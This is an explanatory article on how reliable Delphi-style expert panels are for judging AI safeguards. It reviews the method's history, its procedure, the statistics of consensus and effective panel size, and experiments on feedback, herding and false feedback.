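# How reliable are Delphi-style expert panels for judging AI safeguards?

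## How a Delphi panel works and what it would mean for it to be right

In the Delphi method, a group of experts answers the same written questions over two or more rounds, without knowing who gave which answer. Between rounds, the organisers show the experts a summary of the group's answers, and each expert may then revise their own. At the end, the organisers report where the group agrees. Delphi is one type of structured expert elicitation, a term for any procedure with fixed rules for obtaining and combining expert judgments.

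Researchers mostly use Delphi panels when better evidence is missing. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) notes that many disciplines use the resulting consensus as a form of empirical evidence, especially where other evidence is absent or inconclusive. This is often the case for AI safeguards, which are technical, organisational or legal measures meant to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Many people have proposed safeguards but few have measured their effects, so researchers ask panels instead.

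### From bombing estimates to medical guidelines

A group at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method for the US Air Force in the late 1940s and early 1950s. *‘More of an art than a science’?* (Drumm, Bradley and Moriarty, 2021) describes the first exercise, which RAND wrote up in a classified report of 1951. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to estimate, from the viewpoint of a Soviet planner, how many atomic bombs an attack on the United States would need. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, according to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. After a few questionnaires the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360, but nobody has ever found out which figure was right.

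Twelve years later, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published the first journal article on the method, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They gave its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". In the 1970s social scientists and business researchers began using it to forecast events and judge the likely effects of policies. Medicine has been the biggest user since the 1980s, and doctors use the method to write treatment guidelines and choose measures of good care. Khodyakov (2023), a RAND researcher, reports a count of about 20,000 articles that use or discuss the method, nearly two-thirds of them in medical journals.

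### The procedure, step by step

For example, in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024) surveyed Delphi specialists over three Delphi rounds to develop a checklist of what every published Delphi study should report.

The organisers first choose the panel. Niederberger and colleagues searched two databases of publications, found 1,072 authors with experience of the method, and reached 934 of them by email. Ninety-one completed the first round. Most organisers are more selective. Niederberger and Spranger (2020), in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, pooled twelve reviews covering 883 health studies and found panels of three to 731 people, usually a few dozen at most. Organisers typically picked members by institution, experience or recommendation, and hardly ever at random.

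The next step is to prepare the items, which are the statements or questions that the panel will judge. Organisers usually draw them from the literature, though in the classical Delphi method the panellists propose the issues themselves in an open first round. The wording of the items matters a great deal, but organisers do not always test it. For *Guidance on Conducting and REporting DElphi Studies (CREDES) in palliative care*, Jünger, Payne and colleagues examined 30 Delphi studies, only five of which reported any trial run of the questionnaire.

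In the first scored round, each panellist answers alone. Niederberger and colleagues asked panellists to rate 65 items from 1 (very unimportant) to 7 (very important), with room for comments on each. Panellists answer alone so that the most talkative don't sway the group. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, pointed to studies of committees where this happened and where members' influence had no significant correlation with their knowledge of the subject.

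The organisers then send the panellists feedback on the group's earlier answers. For a numerical estimate, this is normally the median (the middle answer) and the interquartile range (the span that holds the middle half of the answers). In Dalkey's version, panellists whose answers fall well outside that span must justify them, and the others see the justifications and may reply. In many modern panels, the organisers send only the numbers.

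The panel answers again, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop changing, the group agrees, or a set number of rounds has passed. Panels usually run two or three rounds.

The consensus threshold determines what counts as agreement, so an organiser who chooses it after seeing the answers can influence whether the panel appears to agree. Niederberger and colleagues decided before they started that at least 75 per cent of answers had to be a 6 or a 7. The 75 per cent figure is conventional. It was the median threshold in a review of 100 Delphi studies cited by Drumm and colleagues, where thresholds ranged from 50 to 97 per cent. According to *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, no gold standard exists, and organisers should set the threshold in advance and explain their choice.

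Finally, the organisers write the report. The checklist panel accepted 38 of its 65 items. "External validity", roughly whether a study's findings hold outside the study, fell one vote short of acceptance, with 39 panellists (74 per cent) rating it 6 or 7. (The panel did accept separate items on validity and reliability.) A list of only the consensus items leaves out near misses like this one and any panellists who disagreed with the consensus. Niederberger and Spranger point out that some of the definitions of consensus in use allow up to 40 per cent of a panel to disagree.

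### One item through three rounds

In an invented example, 20 security experts rate the statement "Outside testing of AI models before release would reduce the risk of cyberattacks on hospitals" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The organisers have announced that they will count it as consensus if at least 75 per cent of the panel choose 6 or 7.

| Answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
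|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Share at 6 or 7 | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| Median | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Interquartile range | 4 to 6 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 6 |

After the first round, the panellists learn that the median is 5 and read two comments. One expert, who chose 6, recalls a case in which outside testers found a flaw that a company's own staff had missed. Another, who chose 2, writes that attackers will use older models that nobody tested. Several panellists raise their ratings. After the second round the median is 6, and anyone at 4 or 5 can see that they are below the median. By the third round, 16 of the 20 are at 6 or 7, and the report can state that experts reached consensus. No one has answered the objection about older models, and the expert who raised it is now one of four unnamed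 dissenters.

Nobody tested a model or counted an attack between the first round and the third, though some of the convergence may still reflect learning. Such convergence is routine. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that in most of RAND's exercises a wide first-round spread shrank with every further round. He named three forces that pull answers together (social pressure, rethinking the problem, and information from the feedback) but admitted that he could not yet say how much each contributed. Later experiments have tried to separate their effects.

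Agreement can also rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose all 20 experts stick to their first answers, but eight of the eleven who chose 5 or lower do not come back. Nine of the remaining twelve are at 6 or 7, which is 75 per cent, so the item passes. The checklist panel lost a similar share of its members, shrinking from 91 to 56 (38 per cent), although its mix of countries and disciplines stayed about the same. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, say that people who leave a Delphi might be its worst panellists or just its busiest, and that nobody has settled which.

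### Agreement, reproducibility and accuracy

Agreement is how close the answers of a single panel's members are to one another. Reproducibility is the extent to which other experts give the same answers to the same questions, so measuring it requires a second panel. Accuracy is how close the panel's answer is to the truth, and it can be known only if someone finds out the truth.

The word "reliable" has been used for all of these, which causes confusion. Dalkey used "reliability" for the range of the estimates, which measures how closely the panelists agree. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Sackman judged it by professional standards for psychological tests, under which a reliable test gives the same result when repeated. A narrow final range makes a panel reliable in Dalkey's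 sense, but it doesn't show that repeating the exercise would give the same result.

Suppose a second group of 20 security experts goes through the same three rounds as the invented panel and ends at 75 per cent, reproducing the finding. Some years later, someone compares attacks that used tested models with attacks that used untested ones and finds that the testing made no difference. Both panels were wrong in the same direction. This could happen if the 40 experts had trained in the same few places, read the same two company reports and generalised from the same memorable case. A third panel from that profession would then very likely have agreed with the other two.

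A panel can also be right without agreeing. Suppose five experts estimate that a measure cuts a risk by 0, 10, 20, 40 and 70 per cent. No consensus rule would count this as agreement, but if the true figure is 20, their median is exactly right. Rowe and Wright therefore warn against adding rounds just to force agreement. Panellists may have good reasons to differ, and forcing them to agree would then destroy the information in the spread of their answers.

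People who write manuals on the method already know this. Jünger and colleagues caution that consensus does not necessarily mean the panel has found the correct answer, and that the outcome can only be as reliable as the available evidence and the participating experts. When a question has a checkable answer, an organiser can see whether the median moved towards it, and in RAND's exercises it did so more often than not. When no check is possible, Dalkey wrote in 1967, "all we can say is that opinions do converge during the exercise." Most questions about AI safeguards cannot at present be checked.

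### Four questions about one safeguard

A panel can be called accurate only if its question has an answer that could be true or false. Delphi questionnaires often ask about several different things, which the methods wiki Sustainability Methods lists as the likelihood of future situations, the desirability of goals, the importance of issues and the feasibility of policies. For a safeguard, four questions are worth separating.

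| Question | How an item might read | What would bear on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it desirable? | Developers should submit their models to outside testing. | Values, costs, other priorities |
| Is it feasible? | By 2028 there will be enough qualified testers to examine every major model. | A count of testers and models |
| Would it work if well carried out? | Competent testers with full access would find most of the flaws that attackers could use. | A trial in which someone plants known flaws and counts how many the testers find |
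| By how much would it cut a stated risk? | By what percentage would outside testing lower the number of hospitals that AI-assisted attacks shut down in 2028? | A comparison of attacks with and without the testing |

Only the last two concern whether the safeguard works. An expert can favour outside testing because it is cheap, or because the public has a right to know, while doubting that it stops any attacks. If the questionnaire asks whether the measure is "important" or "recommended", that expert's high score counts towards the total, which a reader may mistake for a finding about effectiveness. The last two can also differ. If testers find nearly every flaw but the developer ignores their report, the safeguard works when well carried out but barely reduces the risk.

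The invented item, "would reduce the risk", resembles the fourth question but doesn't fully capture it, because the statement is true even if the risk drops by only one per cent. An expert who is certain of a two per cent cut ought to answer 7. Another who sees a 60 per cent chance that the risk halves, and a 40 per cent chance that nothing changes, expects an average cut of 30 per cent and might reasonably answer 5. The consensus count treats the first as a supporter and the second as a dissenter, though the second expects fifteen times the benefit. An agreement scale measures how confident people are that a statement is true, so estimating the size of an effect requires a separate question with a numerical answer.

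Whether a measure works is a causal question, and medicine has long been wary of settling such questions by consensus. Niederberger and Spranger cite guidance from a US health agency that put Delphi studies at the lowest level of evidence for causal claims, below trials and correlational studies. Doctors still use them where trials would be unethical or impractical, as is often the case in the care of dying patients. Delphi studies rank low because panel members only pool what they already know. If none of them has seen a safeguard tested, their combined judgment still lacks that evidence.

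An answer can be scored, meaning compared with what happened, only if it is tied to an observable outcome. The item has to specify the outcome and a date. For the fourth question it also has to specify a comparison, because attacks may fall for other reasons. If every developer adopts a safeguard at once, there is nothing to compare with. When an expert gives an event a 30 per cent chance and it happens, that does not by itself show the expert was wrong. Over many such forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

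### How many independent experts a panel is worth

If a panel gives numerical answers, how much more we should trust 272 experts than 24 depends on whether they make the same mistakes. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. A short calculation gives that number for a panel.

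Let each of $n$ experts estimate the same quantity, such as the percentage by which a safeguard cuts a risk. Each estimate equals the truth plus an error. Assume that the errors all have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that the average correlation between two experts' errors is $r$. The variance of the panel's mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$. There are $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ each and $n(n-1)$ covariances that average $r\sigma^2$, so

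$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

The mean of $m$ fully independent experts would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective panel size:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

When $r = 0$, every expert counts in full, and when $r = 1$, the whole panel counts as one person. For values in between, $m$ cannot exceed $1/r$, however many people the organisers recruit. The table gives $m$ for panels of 24, 76 and 272, the sizes of three recent expert studies on AI.

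| Average correlation $r$ | 24 experts | 76 experts | 272 experts | Ceiling ($1/r$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 76 | 272 | none |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At $r = 0.3$, the extra 248 people in the largest panel add about a quarter of one independent expert. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 5.3 independent experts, well over the equivalent for 272 experts with a correlation of 0.3. This is a good reason to follow Rowe and Wright's advice to recruit between five and 20 people from different specialities. They also cite Robin Hogarth's 1978 modelling, in which adding members stopped improving accuracy once groups reached a certain size.

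The reason for the ceiling is easier to see if one splits each expert's error into a part that everyone shares (a misleading report that they have all read, say) and a part peculiar to that expert. The variance of the mean then becomes

$$r\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Adding people to a panel reduces the individual part of its error but not the shared part. The spread of answers within the panel reflects only the individual part, because a mistake that everyone makes moves all the answers together. A second panel from the same profession would make the same shared mistake and so reproduce the first panel's answer.

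The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates and only loosely to the share of people who tick 6 or 7. It also describes errors at the time the organisers take the average. Feedback between rounds can raise $r$ by drawing the answers together, so independent errors in the first round do not guarantee independent errors in the last.

The largest caveat is that the value of 0.3 for $r$ is an assumption, chosen here to show how the arithmetic works. Researchers seldom measure the real value. To do so, they would need to ask the same experts many questions with known answers, on subjects close enough to the panel's for the results to carry over. Few such questions exist for AI safeguards. If $r$ were 0.05, the panel of 272 would be equivalent to about 19 independent experts instead of three, and the members' answers about the safeguards would not show which figure is right.

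## Tests of Delphi on questions with known answers

Researchers can test a Delphi panel by asking it questions whose answers they know but the panellists do not. A team at RAND did this in the spring and summer of 1968, and *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports the results.

### RAND's almanac experiments

The panellists were paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 14 groups of 11 to 30. They estimated figures of the kind found in an almanac, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 or of women marines at the end of the Second World War. Dalkey wanted questions that the students could not answer from memory but could reason about. The students estimated twice, and saw their group's median and interquartile range in between.

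Dalkey compared the medians of the two rounds on 220 questions. The second-round median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, the same on 80 and further away on 51, almost a quarter of the total. When the median moved, it moved closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time. In each of the eleven groups, at least as many medians improved as got worse.

The improvements were also small. Dalkey plotted the errors before and after feedback, found little distance between the two curves, and called the gain "not particularly impressive". This was partly because many first-round medians were already close to the truth. When they were very close, revision was more likely to worsen them than improve them.

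The answers converged much more than they improved. In the first round, the spread of a group's answers was a fair guide to its accuracy, since questions with a wider spread had a larger average error. By the second round, the spread had shrunk proportionally more than the error, so a group was further from the truth than a first-round group with the same spread. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. Anyone who reads a narrow final range as a sign of accuracy will therefore be overconfident. The first-round range is the better guide, but many Delphi reports leave it out.

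Dalkey also measured reproducibility by drawing pairs of groups at random from the pool of students and correlating their medians over 20 questions. The medians of larger groups correlated more strongly. But Dalkey remarked that real advisory groups are probably never chosen at random from the same pool.

Face-to-face discussion did no better than questionnaires. In one comparison, the questionnaire groups were more accurate on 13 of 20 questions, a margin that chance could easily produce. In another, students who had completed two Delphi rounds then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. Nine median answers became more accurate and eight became less accurate.

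### Why the median moves towards the truth

If every panellist moved to the median, the panel would agree perfectly but its answer would not change, so agreement alone can't improve the answer. Dalkey divided each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers were more accurate on average. When the swingers move towards the group's average, that average shifts towards the holdouts' answers, and so usually towards the truth.

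The arithmetic is simple if one uses means. Let a share $h$ of the panel hold out, with mean answer $H$, while the rest start with mean answer $S$. The panel's mean is $M = hH + (1-h)S$. If the swingers move a fraction $k$ of the way from $S$ to $M$, the new mean is

$$M' = M + k\,h(1-h)(H - S).$$

Suppose four of ten panellists say that a measure cuts a risk by 24 per cent and refuse to change their answer, while the other six say 54. The mean is 42. The six then move halfway to it, to 48, and the new mean is 38.4. This is an improvement if the true figure is 20, but it makes the panel less accurate if the true figure is 54, as the six first said. The formula takes no account of the true figure and moves the panel towards whoever refuses to move. If the rounds went on for long enough with the same people holding out, the mean would end up at their answer.

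Delphi works only if the people who keep their answers know more than those who change them. On almanac questions, they often did. Rowe and Wright found the same pattern in a 1996 experiment, where panellists who were more accurate at first changed their answers less. But among Dalkey's students, whether someone changed an answer depended mainly on its distance from the median and much less on its distance from the truth. Someone who starts near the median has little reason to change, informed or not. Dalkey also found that the groups improved somewhat more than his model could explain.

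Rowe and Wright describe a rival theory, in which the panelists who change their answers most are the least confident. On that theory, Delphi helps when confidence matches knowledge and does harm when it doesn't. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Dalkey asked students to rate their own competence or confidence, and those who rated themselves highly were never more accurate as a subgroup. The correlation between self-rating and accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65, depending on the group. Rowe and Wright list two later Delphi experiments in which self-ratings seemed to have some validity and four in which they had none.

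The most direct evidence for the condition comes from a 1971 experiment by Jolson and Rossow, which Rowe and Wright summarise. One panel consisted of staff from a computing company and another of naval personnel. Under the same procedure, the panels became more accurate over the rounds on almanac questions from their own fields and less accurate on questions from outside them.

The students' self-ratings did not identify the best estimators, but the group's average self-rating helped identify the questions the group had got right. When ratings were high and answers lay close together, the median was typically off by about 15 per cent. When ratings were equally high but answers were the most spread out, it was off by a factor of nearly five. Dalkey hoped that the average self-rating and the spread of answers could together show how solid a panel's answer was. Before using them on a new subject,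 an organiser would need to check that the relationship still holds, using questions on that subject with known answers.

### Sackman's critique and the replies

Five years after Dalkey's report, Sackman advised companies and governments to drop conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it. He thought the method produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", encouraged snap judgments on complex issues, and presented raw opinion as systematic prediction. He also argued that the answers of experts and laymen were often indistinguishable. He considered a panel's accuracy suspect unless someone linked its questions to something that could be checked independently.

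Dalkey's experiments had such a check, so this last objection applies mainly to the hundreds of panels that companies and agencies had run without one. Sackman, who had looked at about 150 studies, conceded that he had suggested but not proven that most Delphi results were unreliable.

In 1975, the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an entire issue to replies to Sackman's critique. OBrien (1978) recounts in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* that Helmer, one of the method's inventors, called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost wholly on misconception. Twiss, another commentator, objected that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support, but thought that nobody could dismiss them entirely because RAND had published them. Helmer accepted that many other criticisms of Delphi were justified and called for more research.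 In *Problems in futures research* (1977), he argued that the study of the future has to rely on expert judgement. That is a good argument for asking experts, but it doesn't show that they should answer in rounds with feedback.

OBrien largely sided with Sackman on experts and laymen. In one study, 26 specialists and 25 housewives went through the same two-round Delphi on the future of communications in the home, and their answers differed very little. In another, 192 engineering students answered questions about technology and American values much as a panel of 58 senior scientists and science administrators had. These comparisons are weaker than they look because nobody knew the right answers. The two groups may have been equally good, or the experts may have had no relevant knowledge to offer. Only a few of the studies OBrien reviewed could check experts' answers against the facts. In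 one, experts forecasting US national output between 1953 and 1963 were off by $10 billion on average, compared with $12 billion for a forecast that simply repeated the previous year's increase. OBrien concluded that the validity of Delphi was still unestablished after 25 years of use.

### What later experiments added

Rowe and Wright tallied the results of Delphi experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 1999). Delphi groups beat the simple average of independent answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

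Rowe and Wright's later account says that only five of the twelve wins were studies that reported a significant gain over the rounds, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin that was not statistically significant. The last two, including Jolson and Rossow's, found a benefit only under certain conditions. Both losses were quite clear. In one, the Delphi groups ended up less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items, and in the other they got worse on three of four. The tally also gives small experiments the same weight as large ones and ignores the size of each gain. It supports the claim that Delphi usually helps a little, which is roughly what Dalkey had found.

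Rowe and Wright were themselves wary of the comparison because the experiments differed so much in design. Most used students instead of experts, asked almanac questions instead of meaningful ones, and gave participants only a mean or median as feedback, without reasons. Rowe and Wright compared this to racing a Pekinese to find out whether dogs are faster than cats. They expected a properly run Delphi to do better than the laboratory version. They may be right, but too few of the experiments they counted tested a properly run Delphi to show it. The next section covers the effects of different kinds of feedback.

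In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) fixed at least one of these faults by showing Delphi panellists each other's comments as well as every individual estimate. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups, eleven for each of the four methods. In a nominal group, members write down their estimates, discuss them face to face and then estimate again in private. In a prediction market, they trade contracts whose value depends on the right answer, and the final price serves as the group's estimate. Each group answered ten questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

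| Method | Mean error, in percentage points | Improvement on the average of members' first estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 0.54 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | 0.41 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0.17 |
| Face-to-face meeting | 7.21 | No first estimates collected |

Delphi was the most accurate of the four methods, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. It was the only method that significantly improved on the plain average of its members' first estimates. That improvement looks small next to the effect of averaging. Delphi's error was 3.60 points lower than that of the typical individual's first estimate, and about 3.06 of those points came from averaging the first estimates, which an organiser can do after a single round. The researchers compared the mean of the first estimates with the median of the second, so the switch from mean to median may account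 for part of the remaining 0.54. On three of the ten questions, the Delphi result was on average worse than the first-round mean, though not significantly so.

The Delphi members reported the most disagreement of any group and also the most confidence in their group's answers. Graefe and Armstrong point out that the students probably had much the same general knowledge, so they had little to learn from each other. They expected structured methods to help more when members have different information.

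### From almanac questions to safeguards

Dalkey chose almanac questions because he thought they resembled the questions policymakers ask experts. In both cases, people don't know the answer but have some relevant information and must work out an answer from it themselves. He noted that early experiments with economic and technological predictions had given similar results, though he wanted better-controlled studies to confirm this. He also warned against applying his findings to experts without care.

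Rowe and Wright cite a 1975 study by Brockhoff in which Delphi groups did better than face-to-face groups on almanac questions but worse on forecasts, possibly because the forecasts were harder. They also cite a 1984 experiment by Parenté and colleagues in which repeated rounds improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would happen. Judging whether a safeguard works is more like predicting whether an event will happen than when.

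Real forecasts have had mixed results. *Incorporating Judgments in Sales Forecasts* reports that the American Hoist & Derrick Company used a Delphi panel to help forecast its 1975 sales. The forecast was within one per cent of actual sales, and the company's errors in the previous ten years had been significantly higher. However, this was a single year with no comparison group. For *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), researchers went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast. The predictions had turned out too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

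People who forecast sales soon learn how wrong they were, and over the years this can help them match their confidence to their knowledge. Experts on AI safeguards seldom get such feedback. An expert who refuses to change a judgment may have seen the safeguard fail, may have helped to design it, or may just be stubborn, but all three have the same influence in the arithmetic of holdouts and swingers.

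Feedback is also unlikely to correct a mistake the whole panel shares. Dalkey found signs of such mistakes even on almanac questions, where errors were larger than random scatter around the truth would produce.

Researchers could test Delphi more directly on safeguards that are about to be tried out. For instance, before testers attack a set of protected models, a panel could estimate over two rounds what share of the attacks each protection will stop. Comparing twenty such estimates, as many as Dalkey's students usually made in a session, with the results would begin to show whether the experts who changed their estimates least were more accurate.

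## Experiments on how feedback moves a panel

Panellists who see the group's answers tend to move towards them. They may be learning, because other people's answers are evidence if those people reached them independently. Or they may be herding, which means moving towards the group's answer because it is the group's, not because of new reasons or evidence. The final answers look the same either way. Sackman suspected that most of the convergence came from suggestion. Experimenters can test how strong suggestion can be by giving panellists false feedback about the group's answers.

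### Panels that saw false results

Cyphert and Gant gave a panel false feedback in a 1971 Delphi on the goals of a school of education. The panel had rated one item low, but they reported that it had rated the item high, and in the next round the panel rated it well above average. OBrien lists three experiments that gave panels false first-round results. In all three, the panel's mean moved toward the false results, and OBrien concluded that an organiser can use Delphi to guide opinion as well as to collect it.

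*Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) cites, among other evidence that panellists tend to follow the majority, a 1975 experiment by Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer. A class rated nine goals for an imaginary transport scheme on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the experimenters showed the class a false distribution of answers for the goal of keeping costs low, with a mean far from the real one. They picked this goal because the class had seemed to agree on it. Several participants moved towards the false mean. The class then saw the real second-round answers, and most of the shift disappeared in the third round. The mean was 6.14 in the first round and 5.86 in the fourth. Scheibe and colleagues attributed the difference to a lasting effect of the false feedback, but it could easily be drift, because the mean for another goal, which had honest feedback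 throughout, changed by 0.9 over the same rounds.

A dissertation from Portland State University, *The statistical manipulation of Delphi statements*, reports stronger effects. Groups of officers who were shown manipulated statistics largely moved to the value the experimenter wanted, and the manipulation worked better with more rounds. Competence at the task offers limited protection. In another experiment, most participants with a mathematical background drifted towards a false group answer when estimating the areas of irregular shapes, even though they were well able to do the task.

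The panellists had some reason to reconsider, because they had been told that most of their colleagues disagreed and had no reason to suspect the organisers. But they changed their answers after seeing only numbers, with no supporting arguments, so an honest report of a mistaken majority would presumably sway them too.

### Honest feedback in real panels

Barrios and colleagues studied honest feedback in five Delphi panels on schizophrenia, one for each of five health professions. The 628 experts who completed the process judged whether each of 160 to 184 aspects of patients' functioning was relevant to assessing or treating the illness. They then saw what percentage of their panel had said yes, along with their own earlier answer, and judged again. They changed only 11 per cent of about 107,600 ratings.

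Agreement that an item was relevant usually rose in the next round if at least 75 per cent of the panel had already called it relevant, and usually fell if fewer had. The odds of a rise were about 15 times higher at or above that threshold than below it. On items where the majority was 75 per cent or more, about 12 per cent of ratings had gone against the majority, and nearly half of these switched to agree with it. Only about 4 per cent of the ratings that had agreed with the majority switched the other way.

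This looks like herding, but the study had no comparison group that answered twice without feedback. People who fill in a long questionnaire twice are never fully consistent. Someone who ticked "no" by mistake on an item that nearly everyone accepts will probably tick "yes" the second time, whatever the feedback. Such mistakes would explain some of the switching to the majority, but they would not push support for items away from 75 per cent in both directions. Barrios and colleagues had told the experts to keep the final list as short as possible, and they suggest that some items lost support because experts may have stopped supporting those that seemed to be falling short.

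The usual consensus threshold is also 75 per cent, so feedback of this sort raises agreement on items that start above the threshold and lowers it on items that start below. This makes the panel look more decided in a Delphi report than its members were when they answered alone.

Age, profession and experience explained little about which panellists changed their answers. According to Barrios and colleagues, Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) and an Australian football forecasting study by Bolger and others (2011) both found that panellists who changed their answers mostly moved towards the majority. The football study also found no link between professional characteristics and changing an answer. These findings and the mixed evidence from earlier experiments suggest that an organiser cannot count on better-informed panellists to keep their answers when the majority disagrees.

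### Can panellists tell a good reason from a large majority?

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, separated the majority's influence from its usual tendency to be right. They asked 252 people recruited online to make ten short-term yes-or-no forecasts. Each participant then saw six to 18 other answers with reasons. Two-thirds of these answers always disagreed with the participant's own, so anyone who had answered correctly faced a majority for the wrong answer.

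Few participants were swayed, and at most slightly more than one answer in ten changed. Facing twelve opponents instead of four, or seeing a wider variety of reasons, made little practical difference. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but less confident people did not. Participants conformed much less than the schizophrenia panels did, perhaps because a two-to-one majority is less persuasive than a nine-to-one majority, or because they also had reasons to weigh.

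About as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so accuracy did not improve. But most people had been right at first on eight of the ten questions, so there were more right answers that could change to wrong than wrong ones that could be corrected. If 35 answers in 100 start out wrong and five change in each direction, then one in seven of the wrong answers has changed but only one in 13 of the right ones. The participants were therefore probably somewhat better than chance at knowing when to change their answers. The same people might have become more accurate in an ordinary panel, where the majority would have been right on most of these questions.

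Evidence from RAND also favours giving panellists more than a summary of the group's answers. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) had two groups answer 20 general-knowledge questions and varied the feedback they saw before revising their answers. More detailed statistics about the group's answers were no better than the median and quartiles. But when the experimenters added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, bringing in information from outside the group, accuracy improved significantly and more answers changed.

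In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, participants who saw fellow panellists' reasons changed their forecasts less than those who saw statistics, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate. Those who saw statistics had no similar gain in accuracy.

Researchers can also ask panellists why they changed their scores. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues did this in *'Vicarious thinking' was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, which covers three surveys on which outcomes to measure in trials of anal, gastric and prostate cancer treatments. Patients and health professionals could give a reason whenever they moved a score between the categories "not important", "important" and "critically important". A major reason was vicarious thinking, or considering how things look to someone else, and seeing the survey results encouraged it. This is real learning when panellists are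 rating importance, because a surgeon who sees that patients care a great deal about a side effect has found out something relevant. The surgeon would learn much less this way about whether an operation works. Also, panellists who simply followed the crowd may not say so, or even know it.

### Randomised trials inside medical Delphis

An organiser can measure the effect of feedback in a real panel by randomly assigning panellists to receive different feedback. Brookes and others (2016) did this three times, in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback within Delphi surveys*. Patients and health professionals used a scale from 1 to 9 to rate items for possible inclusion in lists of essential outcomes or information. Before the second round, some saw only their own group's ratings, and the rest saw both groups' ratings side by side.

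The kind of feedback did not affect how many ratings people changed, or by how much, but it did affect how often patients and professionals agreed. When they had seen each other's ratings, they agreed on whether to keep 74 to 94 per cent of the items, depending on the survey, compared with 65 to 82 per cent when they had seen only their own group's. The two kinds of feedback also produced different lists, with 3 to 22 per cent of items passing under one and failing under the other. Some of that difference must be chance, since any panel split at random will disagree about items near the threshold, but the greater agreement between patients and professionals appeared in all three surveys.

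An organiser can therefore influence the result, without falsifying anything, by choosing whose answers to show. A panel on AI safeguards might contain company engineers and outside critics. If each group sees only its own median, the two groups will probably stay further apart than if each sees both medians, even though the safeguards are the same.

Many Delphi organisers remind experts of their own earlier answers as a courtesy, but the reminder also anchors experts to those answers. Barrios and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Meijering and Tobi (2018) in which experts who saw their own initial ratings changed their opinions less.

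### Why convergence helped one crowd and not another

Two experiments on crowds seem to contradict each other. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students to estimate geographical facts and crime statistics five times. Students who saw others' estimates between attempts converged and became more confident, but as a group they did not become more accurate. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had more than 1,300 people make estimates, mostly in networks of 40. When everyone could see the answers of the same number of others, the group's estimate became more accurate as its members converged. When everyone could see one central person's answer, the group moved towards it, which could make the group's estimate more or less accurate.

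The arithmetic of holdouts and swingers extends to people who each move by a different amount, and it shows how both results are possible. Suppose that panellist $i$ starts at $x_i$ and moves a fraction $k_i$ of the way to the group's mean $M$. The new mean is

$$M' = M + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k_i (M - x_i) = M - \mathrm{Cov}(k, x),$$

where the last term is the covariance between how readily people move and where they started. If the two are unrelated, the covariance is zero, so the answers bunch together around a mean that stays put. This is roughly what Lorenz and colleagues saw. If people with worse estimates move more readily, the mean shifts towards the truth. Becker and colleagues found such a relationship, since their less accurate participants revised more. Their larger groups and larger sample also made a modest gain easier to detect.

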